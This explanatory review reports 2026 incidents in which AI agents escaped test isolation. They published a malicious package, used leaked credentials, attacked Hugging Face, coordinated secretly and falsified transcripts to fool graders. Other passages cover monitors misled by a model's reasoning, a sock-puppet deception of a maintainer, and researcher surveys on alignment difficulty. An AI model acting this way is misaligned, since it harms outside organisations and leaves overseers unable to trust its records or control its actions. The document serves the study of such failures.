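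An unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the target on the internet, tested whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it noticed a real company's name.

In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty worked much better. With them, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

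The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It found a document telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent hundreds of steps trying to get the email account it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

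Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had misinformed the models in its prompts, and they had then acted, "arguably reasonably", as if everything they met was part of the exercise. By September, the company had decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the conduct to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

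To test for bias, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. These copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise evidence of real systems, but explained it away or ignored it when it had a task to finish.

The model acted recklessly in replays that began as it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. A flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it was the latest message,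 but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weaker evidence. In 234 steps, Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, and in 44 of these the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic does not treat this as decisive, because such tools can produce false content.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises, which employees found more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Better measurements might have changed the decision.

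### The attack on Hugging Face

The Claude models used access that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and many of the tasks are impossible. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

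OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages in a shared service for downloading software, and others soon replied. OpenAI later brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data.

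Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the flags, so they could have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check, so many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how to fool the grader.

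Many agents identified the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part. Another hesitated over causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people.

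The agents also learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain false entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader, not people. However, people investigating an incident read the same transcripts and could also be misled.

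OpenAI made mistakes too. One of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp its significance. The company monitored models' written reasoning in many other settings but not in these tests. Its current monitors would have raised an alarm there more than a day before the breach. An earlier training run that contributed to the research model had also rewarded increasingly complex cheating.

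### A government test

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4, in its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. This time the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### Wrong aim, poor judgment or human error?

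Human error contributed to every case that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail, but it explains some better than others. The Opus 4.6 version tried to stop and could not, so the people who built the exercise bear most of the blame. Opus 4.7 showed poor judgment about permission. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had. The research model judged its evidence badly, but it did behave differently when it was certain that a target was real.

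Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it often continued after stating that it might do real damage. The OpenAI agents come closest to having a wrong aim. They tried to satisfy a grader, and many put this ahead of both the assigned task and the rules. This is reward hacking on a large scale, but it does not show that they pursued power for its own sake.

Whether a model's behaviour counts as misaligned also depends on the alignment target. Opus 4.7 arguably followed its literal instructions, since its prompt set no limit on where to look for the flag, but it did not do what Anthropic intended. OpenAI's agents failed by both standards, because their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw.

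All these cases are failures of task reliability, one of the three concepts that Jha and colleagues distinguish, but they differ on another, takeover avoidance. Each Claude model worked alone, kept to its exercise and did not hide what it did. OpenAI's agents coordinated in secret, tampered with records and later gained administrator control of part of the company's own research systems. Even so, experts cited by Fortune (2026) consider the OpenAI incident far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

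Calling an incident a human error does not rule out misalignment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases, but also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails. The negligence standard that Großmann recommends helps here because it depends on what the model could have worked out at the time. Other copies of Mythos 5 showed that it could have worked out a great deal.

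### Risk reports and everyday use

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. More broadly, in the August 2026 edition of its periodic risk report, the company accepts that its models have known forms of misalignment but rates the expected harm from them as low. It considers a catastrophe less likely to arise from customers' use of the models than from its own, and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one. These judgments concern extreme harm and do not measure how often Claude cuts corners in ordinary use.

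Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports 44 documented incidents of cheating, overreaching and similar conduct. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

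An automated classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in about 2–4% of the training episodes of five recent Claude models. In the most common kind, a model identified a rule but broke it because the tests would not check for compliance. However, these were training exercises, and some had faults that encouraged such shortcuts.

Outsiders have only partly checked the companies' conclusions. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the text of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

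### What incident data leaves out

Nobody can turn these cases into a reliable rate. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the records it searched. Six of those runs were among the 141,006 in its first search, or one in 23,500. In the British test, the rate for a broader class of unsanctioned actions was about one in five. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how many times a model could reach outside systems and had no honest way to finish its task, and no company has published that number.

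The public also knows mainly what companies have chosen to look for and disclose. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected its intruder but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for the outside investigation, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had occurred. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. Public databases do not provide the missing information. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor,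 is AI-generated.

Investigators then have to infer motives from what remains. The Decoder reported that the OpenAI agents wanted to steal test solutions, and OpenAI also named the search for solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded that information about the grader mattered more. They had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

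A model's written reasoning can mislead AI monitors in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Aviation has a stronger system for reporting and investigating incidents than AI does. Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents, and an official body separate from the airline investigates the worst of them. Regulators also know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate incident rates. In medicine, drug manufacturers must report serious side effects that they learn of, but in many countries doctors' reports are voluntary and many cases go unrecorded. AI companies' legal duties to report incidents are newer and narrower than those in either industry, and people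 investigating an AI incident may have to rely on records that the AI agents involved were able to edit.

### Incidents compared with experiments

The incidents support several experimental findings. Impossible tasks led agents to cheat, as they do in ImpossibleBench, and agents joined in when they saw others cheating, as in Vaid's experiments. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

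In other ways, the incidents looked unlike the best-known experiments. The models in the blackmail scenarios faced replacement or a conflict over goals, but the Claude models were just trying to finish an exercise. Some OpenAI agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others, whereas many experiments with teams resulted in neglected duties and blocked accounts.

Evaluation awareness made models behave better in peralice's experiment, but not in these incidents. Mythos 5 and the research model did real-world harm while insisting that they were in a simulation.

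Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of this. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution. The company has since built one, with a simulated internet. In that exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Because the surroundings were fake, the test cannot show what these models would do on the real internet.

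## Surveys of researchers

Experiments and incidents show how particular models behave, but they do not settle how hard alignment is, so people on all sides of the debate appeal to expert opinion. Surveys can measure how many researchers share a worry and how much their estimates differ, but they cannot show who is right. Their results also depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded.

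### What AI researchers think of the problem

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They responded in October 2023, and the response rate was 15%. Most saw only a random selection of the questions. The results appeared in a journal in 2025.

Some respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook. Russell warned that a highly capable system would give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", much as Wiener had warned about the bottle factory. They then answered three questions about it:

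- *"Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"* 41% called it very important and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field, which makes 54%.
- *"How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?"* 36% said harder and 21% much harder, which makes 57%.
- *How valuable is it to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI?* Most did not think it more valuable.

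In a separate question, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. This is compatible with the answer about value, because safety research covers much more than Russell's problem, and a person can want more of it without ranking that problem above the rest of AI.

Respondents also estimated how likely advanced AI was to have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

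For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint server in June and July 2024. It included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

Alignment and control made up 4.0% of the answers, and existential risk made up 3.4%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) came up more often. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

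Two response rates are cited for this survey because they count different people. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, the share of invited authors who started it (7,595 people). Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The researchers analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, after removing people who had not ticked the consent form. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey, and its *FAQ* defending that survey's methods compares the 4.3% with the 2023 survey's 15%. It would be fairer to compare the 7.6% who started with that 15%, or the 5.3% who finished with the 14% who reached the last question in 2023. The 2023 survey had the higher response rate either way, probably in part because it paid people about $50 each, while O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing.

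### A rating compared with a single worry

The same person could have given both sets of answers, even though the two surveys seem to contradict each other. Suppose a researcher considers Russell's problem very important, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and worries most about people losing their jobs. In 2023 this researcher would have been among the 54% and matched the median estimate of that risk. In 2024 they would have written "jobs" and been counted as not mentioning alignment.

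Respondents' ratings of a problem they have just read about show how serious they find it. If they are asked to name only their biggest worry, a danger that everyone takes seriously can score zero if everyone is more worried about something else.

In the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated 11 scenarios by how much concern they deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. AI researchers therefore ranked their worries similarly in both surveys, even though the headlines differed.

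The 4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues defined their categories. They counted false answers from chatbots under "performance" (4.0%) and unfair treatment under "bias" (4.5%), and had another category for "black box" models that nobody can explain (3.8%). Many of these problems would count as alignment problems under Jha and colleagues' concepts of task reliability and social judiciousness. Adding all three categories to those for alignment and existential risk gives almost 20%, although the true share is probably lower because some answers belonged to several categories.

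O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. They conclude from their own results that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". Few researchers put existential risk first when answering their open question, but this doesn't show that few take it seriously, because nobody had to say how likely or how bad it would be. AI Impacts accepts that the probabilities are rough guesses, but argues that they at least disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

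### What specialists think

Most of the people in these surveys do not work on alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined how well AI experts know the subject. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. People reached in other ways brought the sample to 111.

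One question was about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. An example is the agent in the shutdown problem that disables its switch. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which understates how familiar the experts were with it.

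People who knew the idea tended to be slightly more worried. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents a short article to read, their opinions barely changed, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Many respondents also held views that seem to conflict. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

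The best source on the views of people who study AI risks professionally is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030.

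On average, the experts gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and about a 17% chance without new precautions. This suggests they think much of the danger is avoidable, but they did not say which precautions they had in mind.

"Catastrophic" had a low threshold here. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion of damage in 2005. US government agencies often value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least 100 times as costly as the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive software failure could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected mass deaths.

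The experts also gave all 24 risks, including toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 70% or more. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and they point out that the risks are probably correlated, which would lower the combined chance. The experts might also have given lower estimates for each risk if they had first agreed on an overall figure.

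People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a small meeting of leaders in the field estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%. Some of this spread came from the wording. One respondent would not have counted a future in which AI systems were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence.

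Even this group did not agree that the field should spend more on misalignment. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more spending on preventing people from seizing power with AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

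A smaller poll by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Among people who voted on an online forum, 84% agreed. A panel of 14 researchers was divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One panellist thought hiding would be a problem only if developers trained models hard against the tools, and another expected an arms race. Neither the voters nor the panellists had to support their answers with evidence.

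### Which open questions look tractable

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers where more research would help, which general estimates of danger do not show. Of the 515 researchers invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 (about 10%) rated areas of technical research that they knew.

Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An area scored high on importance if they agreed that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. It scored high on tractability if they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. These are the ratings for some of the research covered in earlier sections:

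| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Studying models deliberately trained to be misaligned | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
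| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| Tracing a model's internal circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |

The experts were most hopeful about testing and monitoring models, and less hopeful about supervising models with more knowledge than their supervisors or proving that a model is safe. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, so few thought progress was unlikely in every area.

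The researchers surveyed agreed much more about the importance of some areas than others. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points for monitoring agents and 1.7 for tracing circuits. Researchers who disagree about whether people can understand a network's internal workings would naturally disagree about the importance of tracing its circuits.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with four raters, one person changing a 3 to a 5 would raise the average by half a point. The $10 million limit also disadvantages research that needs large teams or many years. The answers are from early 2025, before Kenton and colleagues had trained a model with debate and before models became as good at recognising tests as they are now. Debate may therefore look more tractable today, and testing for deception less tractable.

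### Who answers

The surveys differ so much in whom they reached that their results are best compared side by side.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at AI venues, October 2023 | 15% | How important and how hard is Russell's problem? | 54% very important or more; 57% harder than other problems |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, June–July 2024 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | What one thing worries you most? | 4.0% alignment and control; 3.4% existential risk |
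| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 safety and security researchers, December 2024–March 2025 | About 10% | Would $10 million bring clear progress? | Most hope for testing and monitoring |
| Field | 111 AI experts, published 2025 | About 10% | How well do you know instrumental convergence? | 21% well or fairly well |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk, September–November 2025 | 20% of the invitations they could track | How likely is misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | About 17%, or 9% with precautions |
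| Meeting on existential risk | 59 leaders in the field, February 2026 | – | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100? | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
| CaML | Forum voters and a panel of 14, 2026 | – | Can deceptive AIs hide from interpretability tools? | 84% of voters agreed; panel divided |

In every survey that reports a response rate, at least four-fifths of the people invited did not answer. This could bias the results, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers. If everyone who did not answer the 2023 survey thought the risk was close to zero, the median among everyone invited would be close to zero too.

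AI Impacts has fairly good indirect evidence against such a large bias in its own survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they saw questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought.

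The survey also had two smaller biases. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the danger. These biases shift the results in different directions, and neither is big enough to explain the median.

Selection bias is harder to avoid in the specialist surveys, because people who think AI is safe seldom make a career of studying its dangers. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves and asked them to rate only the risks they knew best, which may be the risks that worry them most. Attendees of the February 2026 meeting had even stronger reasons to be worried. Critics complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought and that guests had received essays arguing for particular priorities.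 Most members of CaML's panel work on preventing suffering on a huge scale, including that of animals and possibly AI systems, and are not typical of alignment researchers.

Leaving out the specialists would not give a neutral answer either. A conference author who has never heard of instrumental convergence may be less biased than a safety researcher but also less informed. The gap between a median of 5% among AI authors and 25% at the meeting could reflect knowledge, selection or both, and no survey so far can separate the two effects.

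### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. They asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. They asked another group the same about every *occupation*, and the corresponding date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

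Even the format of a question affects the forecasts. The answer for tasks was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

The questions about extinction have a similar weakness. Of those who estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47% gave at least 10%. Another group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely, but 51% gave it at least 10%. The four-point difference could be chance, though if the answers were consistent, the narrower event should have had the lower figure. Mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine.

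A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues suggests that estimates of very unlikely events can depend heavily on how the question is asked. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny number. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures of 10% or more, which are hard to explain as the same error. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that many researchers see a real danger, but a much weaker defence of the exact figure, especially as AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction rather than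 other disasters.

### The forecasting record

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. AI experts were more accurate than the public and than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, but they also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

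Respondents to the 2023 survey made a similar mistake about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Even if the novel had appeared immediately, the mathematical solution would not have come until the 2040s. But an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November.

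Experts' forecasts have also been unstable. In a 2016 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. The date had barely changed in the 2022 survey, at 2060, but a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. People often prefer the superforecasters' figure because they have forecast well on other subjects. Todd's results weaken that argument, because superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress. But they could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about extinction. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is less time to solve alignment, but this does not show how hard the problem is.

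Some forecasts closer to alignment will soon be testable, although nobody can score an estimate of extinction the way Todd scored a benchmark. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices. 20% of respondents thought this likely or very likely, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

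## Why specialists disagree about how hard alignment is

Individual specialists disagree even more widely than the survey averages suggest. Field contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Most of the arguments behind such estimates concern four questions: whether developers can correct their mistakes as models improve, whether models that understand human values act on them, whether current methods will work on systems far more capable than people, and whether AI systems will have goals of their own.

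In 2026, two specialists publicly revised their views in opposite directions. In January, David Dalrymple, then a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He had come to think alignment was easier, and according to Transformer, his new figure holds even if nobody makes further progress on it. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, having come to think that powerful AI was closer.

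### Can developers learn from their mistakes?

Engineers make most technologies safe by repairing what goes wrong. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job in December 2025, expects the same of alignment. Transformer quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doubts that any single new model could seize power, because a new model takes a lot of capital to build, it improves slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth.

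Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reached a similar view after being worried in early 2025, when the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied. Leike wrote an internal memo about these concerns, but admits in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, that it "didn't age well". Misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits fell sharply between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to fix the problems. Leike doubts that the models had merely learned to recognise tests, because removing a dataset that encouraged this made Opus 4.5 both less aware of tests and better behaved.

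The best-known opponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first system powerful enough to defeat everyone who might switch it off, because if that system does defeat them, nobody gets a second attempt. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the good behaviour of a system that could not win does not show what a stronger one would do when it could.

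MIRI also expects researchers to have little time for practice. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, argues that AI will not stop at human ability and will probably pass it quickly. For example, within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. If researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at everything) with anything like present methods, MIRI expects human extinction.

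Go is an imperfect guide, since general-purpose models have improved over several years in public view. But progress could speed up once AI systems do most AI research, and Leike concedes that this might leave little time to solve the remaining problems. A misaligned model also would not have to seize power itself, because it could pass on its aims if a company used it to train the next model.

Christiano thinks such an acceleration may be close. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them significantly (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that people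 would lose control of a superintelligence developed at full speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the evidence that alarmed him included hundreds of mathematical results AI systems produced in about a month. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

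Christiano also argues that developers might notice a problem and still be unable to pause and fix it, because a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take 6 to 12 months, though he admits that few people share this view.

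Leike and Garriga-Alonso's position would be weaker if a new model showed a dangerous kind of misconduct with no sign of it in earlier models, or if a known fault remained after several attempts to fix it. Yudkowsky's would be weaker if AI systems did most AI research for several generations while people kept finding and fixing their faults. The improvement during 2025 supports Leike. The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Anthropic's audits had not revealed how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 would act, but the company then built an exercise that did. Two newer models caused severe harm in that exercise less than half as often. Developers could recover from all these failures, so none of them tests Yudkowsky's claim about a failure that leaves nobody able to respond.

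### Do models that understand human values act on them?

As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about human values. Language models instead learn from human writing, which is full of praise, blame and apologies. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that pre-training therefore produces something that "understands human values fairly innately".

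This was also the main reason Dalrymple changed his mind. In a dialogue titled *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls that about 14 years earlier he was not worried about AI risk because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards a "natural attractor" of good values. He later retracted this because game-playing systems such as AlphaZero had persuaded him that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without any moral understanding. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 then brought him back towards his original view. By July 2026, his estimate was 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. The change is notable because he had been a leading advocate of making AI safe through mathematical proof.

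A model can understand a value without acting on it. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models mostly do both, and that apparent counterexamples often show a model guessing what its users want. In one experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a merger. It bought the shares after one colleague warned it about insider trading and another told it that everyone was counting on it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its employers wanted the illegal trade and wanted to be able to deny it. Misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it.

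These results support his narrower claim that models follow the intentions of the people instructing them. They are poor evidence that models have good values, because a trader who objected to breaking the law would not break it almost every time an employer encouraged it. Leike also notes that it would be fairly easy to make an "evil version of Claude" that was just as capable. The same pre-training can therefore lead to very different conduct.

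Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want". At the Toronto lectures, Christiano gave an example from the British government's tests of Claude, which the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and needed a human maintainer to accept it. The agent created a second identity, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent needed to understand people well to think of this, and it used that understanding to deceive the maintainer.

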